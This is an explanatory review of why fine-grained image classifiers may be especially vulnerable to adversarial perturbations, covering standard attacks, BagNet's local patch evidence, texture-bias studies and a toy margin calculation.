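# Adversarial vulnerability in fine-grained image classification: the role of local patch evidence

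## Fine-grained classes, adversarial perturbations and the claim to be tested

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is the label. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Since about 2013, researchers have known that someone with access to one of these networks can compute a change to the pixels that is too small for a person to notice but changes the label. The altered pictures are called adversarial examples.

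Many of the resulting errors seem to be confusions between similar classes. In *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features*, Nakka and Salzmann (2020) attacked four photographs of the black-footed albatross, using two networks trained to tell bird species apart. One network, which weights image regions by learned attention, labelled all four as Laysan albatross, a species of the same family. The other compares image regions with prototypes (stored feature vectors for typical parts of a class), and its wrong labels varied from photograph to photograph. Four photographs only illustrate the pattern, but Nakka and Salzmann drew from such cases a general expectation that similarity between classes makes attacks easier, which also appears in a good deal of later work.

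### Fine-grained classification and its datasets

Fine-grained classification means telling apart classes within one broad category. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Dataset Granularity*, describe it as distinguishing subordinate categories, such as bird species or car models, inside an entry-level category such as "bird" or "car". Four datasets recur in the literature, along with ImageNet, a general collection of 1,000 classes. Cui and colleagues list their sizes:

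| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 200 | 5,994 | 5,794 |
| Stanford Cars (makes and models) | 196 | 8,144 | 8,041 |
| Stanford Dogs (breeds) | 120 | 12,000 | 8,580 |
| FGVC Aircraft (aircraft models) | 100 | 6,667 | 3,333 |
| ImageNet (objects and animals of all kinds) | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 |

Many of ImageNet's classes are fine-grained. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) counts 130 canine classes among the 1,000, most of them dog breeds, and 13 feline ones. Dedicated fine-grained datasets have far fewer images per class. CUB-200 has about 30 training images per species, while ImageNet has nearly 1,300 per class, so comparing a bird classifier with an ImageNet classifier also compares a small amount of training data with a large one.

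Within such a set, most classes are hard to mistake for a given class, but one or two usually resemble it closely. In CUB-200, for example, three of the 200 classes are albatrosses. The class most easily mistaken for the true one is its confusing class, and it is usually the classifier's second choice. One of the measures that Cui and colleagues propose uses only the nearest wrong class for each image. They divide the distance to that class's most central example by the distance to the most central example of the image's own class, then average this ratio over the dataset. An average near one means that a typical image lies about as close to the nearest wrong class as to its own.

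Cui and colleagues call the general property granularity, and a low score means that the classes are very similar. Granularity depends on both the labels and how one measures distance between images. A birdwatcher can easily tell apart two sparrows that look identical to most people, and a network trained on birds likewise separates species that a general-purpose network does not distinguish. So a dataset may be fine-grained for one classifier and less so for another.

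### What an attacker may change

Write x for the image as a long list of pixel values, δ for the change, and f_k(x) for the score of class k. An adversarial perturbation is a δ that satisfies two conditions:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and the label of x + δ differs from the label of x.

The bars denote a measure of size, and ε is the limit on it. The most common measure, L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a limit of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight steps. The alternative, L2, is Euclidean distance, which limits the total change and lets some pixels change more than others. Nakka and Salzmann tested limits of 2/255 and 8/255; other ImageNet work uses limits of 16/255 and higher. To make the label wrong, the attacker must push the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the score of its nearest rival, below zero.

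A threat model is a description of what the attacker knows and may change. The changes just defined are dense small perturbations, which spread over the whole image and stay small everywhere. In a localized patch attack, the attacker may overwrite only one small region, but with any pixel values. *Jujutsu* (2021), a paper on defending against such attacks, describes the region with a mask m that equals one inside the patch and zero elsewhere, so that the attacked image is (1 − m)·x + m·δ, pixel by pixel. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) points out that the same set-up also covers dense perturbations if the mask is extended to the whole image, the search starts from the original image, and the perturbation is kept within a limit such as 8/255.

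The two attacks look very different in practice. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) presented printed patches that an attacker can place in any scene to make a classifier output a class of the attacker's choice, whatever else the scene contains. Defences built for small perturbations may well not work against these patches. In this field, "patch" can also mean any small region of an unaltered image. A network that relies on local patches in this second sense may be vulnerable to both attacks.

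An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a chosen one. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) shows a targeted attack in which an imperceptible change to the image switches the label from golden retriever to cabbage butterfly, so the target class need not resemble the true one. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), therefore reported results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. On ImageNet they sampled 100 candidate classes per image because trying all of them took too much computation.

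Finally, attacks differ in the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the network's weights and compute gradients, which show how each pixel value affects the scores. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it against another. Ozbulak and colleagues note that a perturbation designed to produce a chosen label on one ImageNet model rarely produces that label on another, though it often produces some wrong label. For that reason, studies of transfer have mostly reported untargeted success, often without examining which wrong label the second model gave.

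### Four standard attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). FGSM computes the gradient of the loss (the number that training tries to make small) once, then moves every pixel value by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. They attribute its effect to the very large number of pixels. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values with weights of average size m, the score can change by as much as ε·m·n, so small changes to each pixel can add up to a large one. The method does not require similar classes. FGSM raised the error of a simple linear model that separated handwritten threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%, though at a large ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

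Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same move in small steps, pulling the image back inside the allowed limit after each one. It usually starts from a random point within that limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They took this as a sign that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better.

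DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, has no fixed limit. It estimates the smallest L2 change that alters the label at all. At each step it replaces the boundary between the current class y and every other class k with a flat approximation, whose distance from the image is

|f_k(x) − f_y(x)| / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_y(x)‖,

and moves the image to the nearest one, repeating until the label changes. The numerator is the gap in scores and the denominator is how fast a perturbation can close it, so the nearest class need not be the one with the second-highest score. DeepFool exists only as an untargeted attack, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

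The Carlini-Wagner attack also keeps the perturbation small, but it makes the model predict a chosen target class. It minimizes the squared L2 size of δ plus a penalty equal to the amount by which the highest score among the other classes still exceeds the target's score. A constant κ makes the attack continue until the target's score leads by a set amount, which produces more confident errors.

### The sled dogs

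The idea that adversarial errors cluster among similar classes began as a complaint about ImageNet. In 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio described mistaking one breed of sled dog for another as uninteresting, and they designed an attack that targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used untargeted attacks on two simpler datasets of ten classes each, but switched to targeted attacks with random target classes on ImageNet. They explained in a footnote that an error between closely related classes, such as labelling a German shepherd as a Doberman, may not mean much. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, cited that advice and used targeted attacks for all their ImageNet results.

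These remarks are weak evidence because each gives an example rather than a count, though they do come from people who had looked at a great many attacked images. Ozbulak and colleagues later counted the errors and found that similar classes do account for a large share of them. The switch to random targets also removed most of the phenomenon from the published numbers, because a wrong class drawn at random from ImageNet for a dog picture is another canine only about 13% of the time (129 chances in 999).

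It also caused problems for the study of defences. The usual measure of a defence is robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and the usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Kannan and colleagues added to adversarial training a term that rewards similar scores for the clean and attacked versions of an image, and reported 27.9% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a limit of 16/255. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the released models and got 0.6%, with the network giving the attacker's chosen label in 98.6% of cases. Kannan and colleagues replied that their figure came from other, unreleased models. Engstrom and colleagues also objected to the threat model, because a defence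 that withstands only random targets is weaker than one that withstands any wrong label.

Their untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%, hardly different from 0.6%. When each pixel value could change by up to 16 steps, the network could be pushed to a random target almost as easily as to the nearest breed. If similar classes are easier to reach, the difference will show only at smaller limits or on networks with some robustness.

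The dispute illustrates another hazard, gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because the attack gets poor gradients. The defended network needed more attack steps than an ordinary one but ended up no more robust. Athalye and colleagues found a deliberate or built-in form of gradient masking in seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference. Anyone claiming that one set of classes is harder to attack than another has to rule out gradient masking.

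### Three readings, and a separate claim about the cause

"Adversarial vulnerability is concentrated in fine-grained classification" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

Greater vulnerability in fine-grained classification may mean that less perturbation is needed to make a network confuse similar classes. DeepFool provides the natural measure, the smallest change that alters the prediction, relative to the magnitude of the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found average values of 0.0027 and 0.0019 for two ImageNet networks, against 0.2 for a small network on handwritten digits. ImageNet has many similar classes, but the two tasks also differ in resolution, number of classes and architecture, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these differences. The ranking of the two ImageNet networks also depends on the attack, as GoogLeNet was the less robust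 under DeepFool but the more robust under FGSM.

Or it may mean that attacks succeed more often at a fixed perturbation limit, as Cui and colleagues conclude from their experiments. The success rate at a limit ε is the share of images whose smallest effective perturbation is no larger than ε. Success rate and perturbation size can still give different impressions, because when the limit is large enough, every image fails and all class sets look equally vulnerable. Fine-grained classifiers also make more mistakes on unaltered images, and counting those mistakes as successful attacks makes the fine-grained task look more vulnerable even when no image has been perturbed.

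The remaining possibility is that attacked images are misclassified into classes that resemble the true one. This could hold even if dogs were no easier to attack than teapots, because a dog's nearest wrong class would still be another dog breed. Testing it requires a record of the wrong labels, and *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) proposed metrics that use them, accounting for how similar two labels are in meaning or appearance. On CUB-200 the finding is partly automatic because every wrong label is a bird, so the informative comparison is between close relatives of the true species and other birds. The question makes sense only for untargeted attacks, or for targeted ones that fail to produce the chosen label, since the attacker determines the wrong label when a targeted attack succeeds.

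The claim about local patches goes further than these because it offers a cause. Suppose a network reaches its class scores largely by adding up patch evidence, the support that each small region of the image gives to each class. For two similar classes, most regions support both about equally, so the margin between their scores depends on the few that do not. An attacker can then change the prediction by shifting the evidence in those few regions. How local a network's evidence can be depends on its receptive field, the area of the image that can influence one internal feature.

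The albatrosses only partly fit this explanation. Nakka and Salzmann observed that the attention network relied mainly on the beak for both species, and that the two beaks look alike. Yet the birds differ over most of the body. A black-footed albatross is dark brown nearly all over, while a Laysan albatross has a white head and underside, so there was plenty of evidence outside the beak. On this view, the margin was narrow because the network had learned to rely mainly on the beak.

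A rival explanation does not depend on locality. Nakka and Salzmann themselves named the closeness of different classes in the network's internal features as a key factor, and features that cover the entire image could be as close together as features that cover a beak. Telling the explanations apart requires changing how local a network is while keeping the classes the same, then checking whether similar classes gain more robustness than dissimilar ones.

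## Evidence that image classifiers decide on small patches

The patch explanation assumes that small regions of an image hold enough information to identify its class. The most successful large-scale classifiers before deep learning relied on such regions. These bag-of-features models counted how often each pattern from a fixed visual vocabulary occurred in an image and ignored where it occurred. The best of them reached about 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning that the true class was among the five highest-scoring classes for about 75% of images. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a neural network based on the same idea and called it BagNet.

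### How BagNet works

BagNet is a modified ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network (CNN) with 50 layers. A convolution computes each feature from a small window of the layer below, so the receptive field, the area of the image that a feature depends on, grows with every layer of 3×3 windows until it covers most of the image. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of the 3×3 windows with 1×1 windows, which do not enlarge the receptive field. As a result, each feature in the last layer depends on a square patch only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide.

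The network converts each patch into 2,048 features. A linear classifier, the same one for every patch, turns those features into a score for each class, and the average of the patch scores is the score for the image. If h(x_p) stands for the features of patch p, w_k for the classifier's weights for class k, and P for the number of patches, then

f_k(x) = (1/P) Σ_p w_k · h(x_p).

A patch contributes the same amount wherever it is in the image and whatever surrounds it. Brendel and Bethge give the example of a picture of five unconnected wheels, which would provide more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. A map of the patch scores shows exactly how much each part of the image contributed to the result, whereas such maps are only estimates for an ordinary network.

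With 17-pixel patches, BagNet reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy, about the same as AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom in image recognition. With 33-pixel patches, it reached 87.6%. Later studies ran the released networks again. The table combines top-5 figures from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) with top-1 figures for the BagNets from *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025). Top-1 accuracy counts only the highest-scoring class.

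| Network | Patch as share of image area | Top-5 accuracy | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 0.2% | 70.0% | 41.4% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.3% | 55.1% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 2.2% | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 92.9% | 76.1% |

Top-1 accuracy matters more than top-5 for fine-grained classification, because a classifier that confuses two terrier breeds usually still has the right one among its top five. The 33-pixel BagNet trails ResNet-50 by about 6 points in top-5 accuracy but by about 15 in top-1. It ranks the true class second to fifth for roughly a quarter of images, compared with a sixth for ResNet-50. A classifier limited to small patches seems better at narrowing the choice to a few classes than at choosing among them. However, any weaker classifier might show some of this pattern, and neither study reports how similar the top candidates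 were.

Brendel and Bethge also replaced each patch score with one if it exceeded a threshold and zero otherwise. At the best thresholds, the 33-pixel network lost only 3 to 4 points of top-5 accuracy. So its decisions depend much more on how many patches support a class than on how strongly any one patch does.

### Patches that two classes share

To see what BagNets had learned, Brendel and Bethge searched the ImageNet validation images for the patches that scored highest for a given class. They searched both images of that class and images of all other classes, where a high-scoring patch is misleading evidence. The BagNets recognized flamingos by their beaks, so they easily confused flamingos with other birds such as storks. Typewriter keys often counted as evidence for a handheld computer. The networks identified grooms mainly by the place where a suit meets a neck, which appears in pictures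 of many other classes. For the tench, a large fish, the best evidence was often human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding up their catch.

Classifiers confuse the flamingo and the stork because of their beaks, as they do the two albatrosses. Shared patches can also lead them to confuse otherwise unrelated classes. BagNet and VGG-16, an ordinary 16-layer network, both labelled a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple, and BagNet's map showed that the error came from the apple-like edges of sliced green cucumber. Both networks also labelled a miniskirt with prominent lettering as a book jacket.

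Relying on local evidence therefore leads a classifier to confuse classes that share parts, whether or not the whole objects look alike. Bird species and car models share most of their parts, so many of these errors should be between similar classes, but some should be strange ones, like the cucumber error, between objects that look different overall. Brendel and Bethge chose their examples by hand and did not count how often each kind of error occurs.

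### Whether ordinary networks do the same

BagNet's architecture restricts it to small patches. Brendel and Bethge ran several tests of whether networks without that restriction behave similarly. In the simplest test, VGG-16's class scores correlated with BagNet's at 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88 for patches of 9, 17 and 33 pixels. They treated this as only a first hint, since two networks can reach similar scores in different ways. The two networks also tended to have low accuracy on the same classes.

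Brendel and Bethge ran a more direct test by scrambling images with a texture-synthesis algorithm that keeps the statistics of a network's internal features but destroys the overall layout. A scrambled image of a dog still contains fur, eyes and ears, but they are no longer arranged as a dog. VGG-16 correctly classified 90.1% of the original images and 79.4% of the scrambled ones, many of which people find very hard to recognize. The result applies only to VGG-16, because the algorithm does not work with ResNet or DenseNet networks, for reasons that remain unclear.

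The additivity test does work on all of them. Suppose that δ_1, δ_2 and so on are changes to separate regions of an image. In a BagNet, as long as the regions are farther apart than the patch size, the combined effect on a class score equals the sum of the separate effects:

f_k(x) − f_k(x + Σ_i δ_i) = Σ_i [f_k(x) − f_k(x + δ_i)].

In a network that combines distant regions, the effect of masking several patches together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. For example, a wheel might matter a lot when the bicycle frame is visible and hardly at all when it is not. Brendel and Bethge divided each image into a grid and replaced every second square in every second row, about a quarter of the image, with its average colour. They did this one square at a time and then all at once, and measured how well the summed separate effects correlated with the combined effect across images.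 For VGG-16, regions more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. The deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction, so adding up separate patches describes them less well.

Finally, Brendel and Bethge used BagNet's maps to choose which parts of an image to hide from other networks. Hiding the 100 highest-scoring squares of 8×8 pixels, about 13% of the image, left an average probability for the original label of 0.15 in VGG-16, 0.26 in ResNet-50 and 0.37 in the much deeper ResNet-152. They also chose squares with four standard methods that have full access to the network under test. The best of these, DeepLIFT, left probabilities of 0.16, 0.38 and 0.48. BagNet's maps therefore worked at least as well, although they were computed without any access to the other networks. This means the networks draw on many of the same regions as BagNet, although they may combine them differently.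 The probability again fell less in the deeper networks, which Brendel and Bethge took as a sign that those networks use larger spatial relationships.

### Texture bias and its critics

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and CNNs classify images by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four CNNs then sorted the images into 16 broad categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

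Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every image had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that local texture no longer indicated the class. The share of its answers that followed shape rather than texture rose from 22% to 81%, and it reached 79.0% top-5 accuracy on the restyled images. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches, trained on the same images, reached 10.0%. ResNet-50 can therefore use long-range structure, but ordinary ImageNet training does little to make it do so.

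The cue-conflict test became the standard measure of texture bias, but it has drawn serious criticism. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the supposed textures also contain colour and pieces of outline. The texture covers the background as well as the object, which favours texture in any network that pools evidence over the whole image. The human participants answered by clicking on small icons of object silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

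Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the cue-conflict pictures are often hard to recognize. When ordinary CNNs could choose from all their labels, their top answer matched the shape in only 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. The usual score also doesn't show how well a network recognizes either cue, since 8% against 2% gives the same ratio as 80% against 20%. Kim and colleagues built cleaner shape and texture images for 20 categories and scored each network by how highly it ranked the right label. On these images, ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older test.

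Burgert and colleagues damaged one kind of information at a time instead of using a forced choice. They cut images into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, did the same with a 6×6 grid to disrupt local shape, and smoothed away fine surface detail to suppress texture. The table gives accuracy on the damaged images as a percentage of accuracy on the intact images, again with 16 broad categories.

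| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| CLIP ViT (transformer trained with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. That undermines the claim about texture but weakens the claim about patches much less, because patch evidence includes anything a small region contributes, including a local shape such as a beak. The pieces in the 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel patch lies wholly inside one piece in only about 2% of possible positions. Shuffling would therefore destroy nearly all the evidence of a 33-pixel BagNet too. The collapse of the basic ResNet-50 is thus compatible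 with reliance on patches of that size, but not with reliance on 9-pixel patches, most of which would stay intact.

These tests used 16 or 20 broad categories, so none required a network to tell one dog breed from another. Burgert and colleagues also applied their shuffling and smoothing to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where networks kept an average of 62% of their accuracy after smoothing and 24% after the 6×6 shuffle. Texture thus seems to matter more when the classes are finer, although the images and the scoring method also differed. The Chesapeake Bay retriever was among the classes most dependent on texture. However, on a dataset of cat and dog breeds and another of flower species, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet lost little accuracy from smoothing and a great deal from shuffling. These results are the closest to fine-grained classification, and they suggest that the network relied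 more on small parts and contours than on fur or petal texture.

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, looked for texture reliance in unaltered photographs. They recorded how a network classified thousands of pure texture images, then assigned each photograph the texture whose typical scores were closest to the photograph's own. In a collection of photographs that networks confidently misclassify, over 90% received a texture that did not fit the true class. This result is partly due to the method, because if a network labels a photograph "honeycomb", its scores will resemble those for honeycomb textures whatever the picture contains. When ten graduate students checked the assigned textures on ordinary ImageNet images, they agreed more than 90% of the time for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% of the time for "cobwebbed".

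### Transformers and vision-language models

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into squares, typically 16 pixels wide, and use a mechanism called attention to exchange information between all the squares. Because these models can combine distant regions from the first layer on, they might depend less on local evidence.

Early results suggested that many transformers make little use of the arrangement of the square patches into which they divide an image. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) reported that transformers lost less accuracy than comparable CNNs when the patches were shuffled. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) trained transformers on shuffled images and concluded that the features that survive shuffling are useful for classification but impede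 robustness. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), removing all information about patch position lowered a transformer's ImageNet accuracy by only 1.6%, while scrambling individual pixels across the image lowered it by up to 25.2%.

Like a BagNet, a transformer without position information ignores the order of the patches. But its attention can make the effect of one patch depend on the others, so their contributions may not be additive. Such a network could learn that a hooked beak counts for one species only when there is also a white head somewhere in the picture. The argument about narrow margins depends on evidence being both local and roughly additive, and ignoring patch order does not guarantee either.

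Shuffling tests are also ambiguous. A network may keep its accuracy on shuffled images because it never used the arrangement, or because it has enough other evidence to do without it. To separate these possibilities, Doshi and colleagues used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network that only adds up evidence from separate pieces must give both pictures the same label. They counted a success only when a network recognized both objects, which would happen by chance about 1% of the time with their nine categories.

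The three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels did little better, at 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match images with captions, scored 77.8%, although its ImageNet accuracy was slightly lower. One version of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions, scored 61.1%. When Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in the middle layers of DINOv2 so that each square received information only from its near neighbours, the score fell sharply. Blocking only the near neighbours had almost no effect.

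How a transformer is trained seems to matter more than its architecture. Low scores could partly reflect unfamiliarity with generated paintings, but Doshi and colleagues also compared internal features. In the last layer of ResNet-50, pictures made from the same pieces had more similar features than pictures of the same kind of animal. In EVA-CLIP, a large caption-trained transformer, the reverse was true. Because the paintings deliberately contain no useful local evidence, a high score shows that a network can use the arrangement of pieces when nothing else helps, but the network may still classify a photograph of a bird by its beak.

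Other recent results are mixed. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in all the caption-trained and DINOv2 models they tested, but their definition of shape includes distinctive small parts as well as outlines. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image networks still favour texture and that language guidance during training shifts them towards shape. These results come from a new set of cue-conflict images, which may share some weaknesses of the original set.

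Vision-language models combine an image network with other components to answer questions about images in words. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that such a model's preference for shape or texture depends partly on the wording of the prompt and is not simply inherited from the image network. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that these models recognize both shapes and textures much less well than people do, and that they recognize the shapes of familiar objects much better than abstract shapes. This suggests that they depend on associations with known objects, but it does not show how large a region of the image they use.

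Small patches are thus enough for fairly accurate classification, and many ordinary networks appear to rely on them heavily, especially older networks and those trained only on labels. These experiments do not measure vulnerability to attack, because masking, shuffling and repainting visibly change the image and do not search for the smallest change that alters the label. A network could rely on patches and still have wide margins if enough patches differed between the classes.

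## The argument as a calculation, and what it assumes

A patch-based classifier's margin depends on how many patches distinguish the true class from its rival. How easily an attacker can close that margin also depends on how a small pixel change affects each patch. A two-class model with BagNet's averaging rule makes both quantities explicit.

Divide an image into N patches. Each patch p contributes an evidence difference d_p, which is its support for the true class minus its support for the rival. The margin is the average:

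m = (1/N) Σ_p d_p.

Let N be 100. An informative patch contributes a difference of 2, and every other patch contributes 0. Two dissimilar classes, such as a sparrow and a teapot, might differ in 60 patches, which gives a margin of 1.2, while two species of sparrow might differ in only 5, which gives 0.1. These numbers are invented and no real network is this simple, but the model shows which assumptions the argument needs.

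### A small change to every pixel

Suppose that changing every pixel by up to ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, can lower the evidence difference of every patch by up to 10ε. The margin then also falls by up to 10ε, and the label flips once this drop exceeds the original margin. The threshold is ε = 0.12 for the dissimilar classes and ε = 0.01 for the similar ones, or about 31 and 2.6 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. At the common limit of 8/255, the attack therefore succeeds between the sparrow classes but not between the sparrow and the teapot.

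For the similar pair, most of the attack's effect comes from patches that originally contributed no evidence. The five informative patches hold 10 units of evidence in total. At ε = 0.01, the attacker removes only 0.5 units from them and offsets the other 9.5 by pushing the 95 uninformative patches slightly towards the rival.

If the perturbation affects only the informative patches, the margin of the dissimilar pair falls by 6ε and that of the similar pair by 0.5ε, so both labels flip at ε = 0.2. The similar pair has a smaller margin, but it also has fewer patches that the attacker can use, and the two effects cancel exactly.

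Real networks probably lie somewhere in between. If a share q of the patches is informative, and the perturbation shifts informative patches by sε and uninformative ones by uε, the label flips at

ε* = 2q / (q·s + (1 − q)·u).

| Response of uninformative patches (informative = 10) | 60 informative patches | 5 informative patches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 2.7 |
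| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

So the argument holds only if there are uninformative patches that the attacker can use. There is some reason to expect them in a BagNet, because it scores every patch in the same way. A patch of sky contributes nothing to the choice between two sparrows because it contains no beak, but the network still applies the same beak detection to it, and a perturbation might produce a faint response. A patch with an evidence difference of zero can therefore still be sensitive to changes, but how sensitive it is depends on the network and can't be inferred from the argument about narrow margins.

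The model also predicts mistakes on unaltered images. If the evidence difference of each patch varies independently from image to image with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 100 patches has a standard deviation of 0.1. The similar pair's margin, which averages 0.1, would then fall below zero on about 16% of unaltered images, while the dissimilar pair's margin would almost never do so. A sparrow classifier that is right 98% of the time must therefore have a larger average margin, or patch evidence that varies less, than this example assumes.

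Averaging protects against random variation because most of it cancels, but an attacker can push all the patches the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this difference with handwritten digits. Networks trained on digits with random noise still misclassified at least 86% of attacked digits, while a network trained on attacked digits misclassified 17.9%.

### Margin divided by gradient

The factor of 10 in the example measures how steeply the margin responds to the pixels. For small perturbations, the same calculation works for any network:

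distance to the boundary ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖.

Here ∇m(x) is the gradient of the margin, the list of rates at which the margin changes with each pixel value. For an L2 limit, the bars mean the Euclidean length of the gradient, and the formula gives the distance that DeepFool computes at each step. For an L∞ limit, they mean the sum of the gradient's absolute values, because the attacker can move every pixel by the full amount in whichever direction reduces the margin. In the patch model, this sum is 10 when every patch responds. When only the informative patches respond, it is 6 for the dissimilar pair and 0.5 for the similar pair.

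A small margin alone proves nothing, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any label or distance.

Similarity between classes could make the gradient larger or smaller. In a BagNet, a patch with features h(x_p) contributes an evidence difference of (w_y − w_k) · h(x_p). If the weights for the two classes are nearly equal, both the margin and its gradient are small. If the similar pair had a sensitivity of 0.83 instead of 10, it would be as hard to attack as the dissimilar pair.

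Training may have the opposite effect, since it rewards the network for telling the two classes apart. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) notes that if two training images from different classes lie very close together, and a classifier labels both correctly, its output must change steeply near them.

A network's steepness depends greatly on how it is trained. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) estimated steepness as the largest change in a network's scores per unit of pixel change, averaged over test images. On Restricted ImageNet, which has nine classes, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had a steepness of about 32,200 and kept 7.9% accuracy under a PGD attack limited to 0.005. With adversarial training, the same architecture had a steepness of 288 and kept 82.3% accuracy under that attack, while accuracy on clean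 images fell only from 93.5% to 90.3%. Both networks were trained on the same classes, so class similarity cannot explain the difference.

Steepness alone, though, predicts accuracy under attack no better than margin alone does. In the same experiment, a network trained with TRADES, which penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, had a steepness of 2,145 and kept 79.9% accuracy under attack. A network trained with a direct penalty on gradients was less steep, at 887, but kept only 62.1%. Each result comes from a single training run, and the attack took only ten steps.

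A hundredfold change in sensitivity can matter more than a twelvefold difference in margin. Raising the sensitivity in the patch model from 10 to 1,000 lowers the two thresholds to 0.0012 and 0.0001, both smaller than one step of 1/255. The similar pair is still twelve times closer to its boundary, but an attack at any commonly used limit succeeds on both pairs.

The formula assumes that the margin changes at a constant rate, which is only roughly true. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks along the straight line from an image to its FGSM-perturbed version and found them less linear in that direction than in random ones.

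Yang and colleagues proved a version that holds exactly. If no class score can change by more than L per unit of distance near the image, no perturbation smaller than m/(2L) can flip the label. The factor of two appears because the true class's score can fall while the rival's rises. This result can guarantee that an image is safe but cannot show that it is vulnerable, because the scores may not change as fast as L in any direction that helps the attacker.

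### Overwriting a few patches

In a localized patch attack, the attacker may overwrite only a limited number of patches. Suppose each patch's evidence difference must stay between −2 and 2, so overwriting an informative patch shifts it by at most 4. The dissimilar pair has 120 units of evidence, so overwriting 30 patches only produces a tie, and the attacker needs 31. The similar pair has 10 units, so 3 patches are enough.

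This result, unlike the one for dense perturbations, does not require uninformative patches to respond to the attack. An attacker who can use only informative patches still succeeds by overturning 31 of the 60 for the dissimilar pair, or 3 of the 5 for the similar pair. The difference between the pairs remains because the attack is now limited by the number of patches it can alter rather than by how much it can change each pixel, and the dissimilar pair has more patches to overturn.

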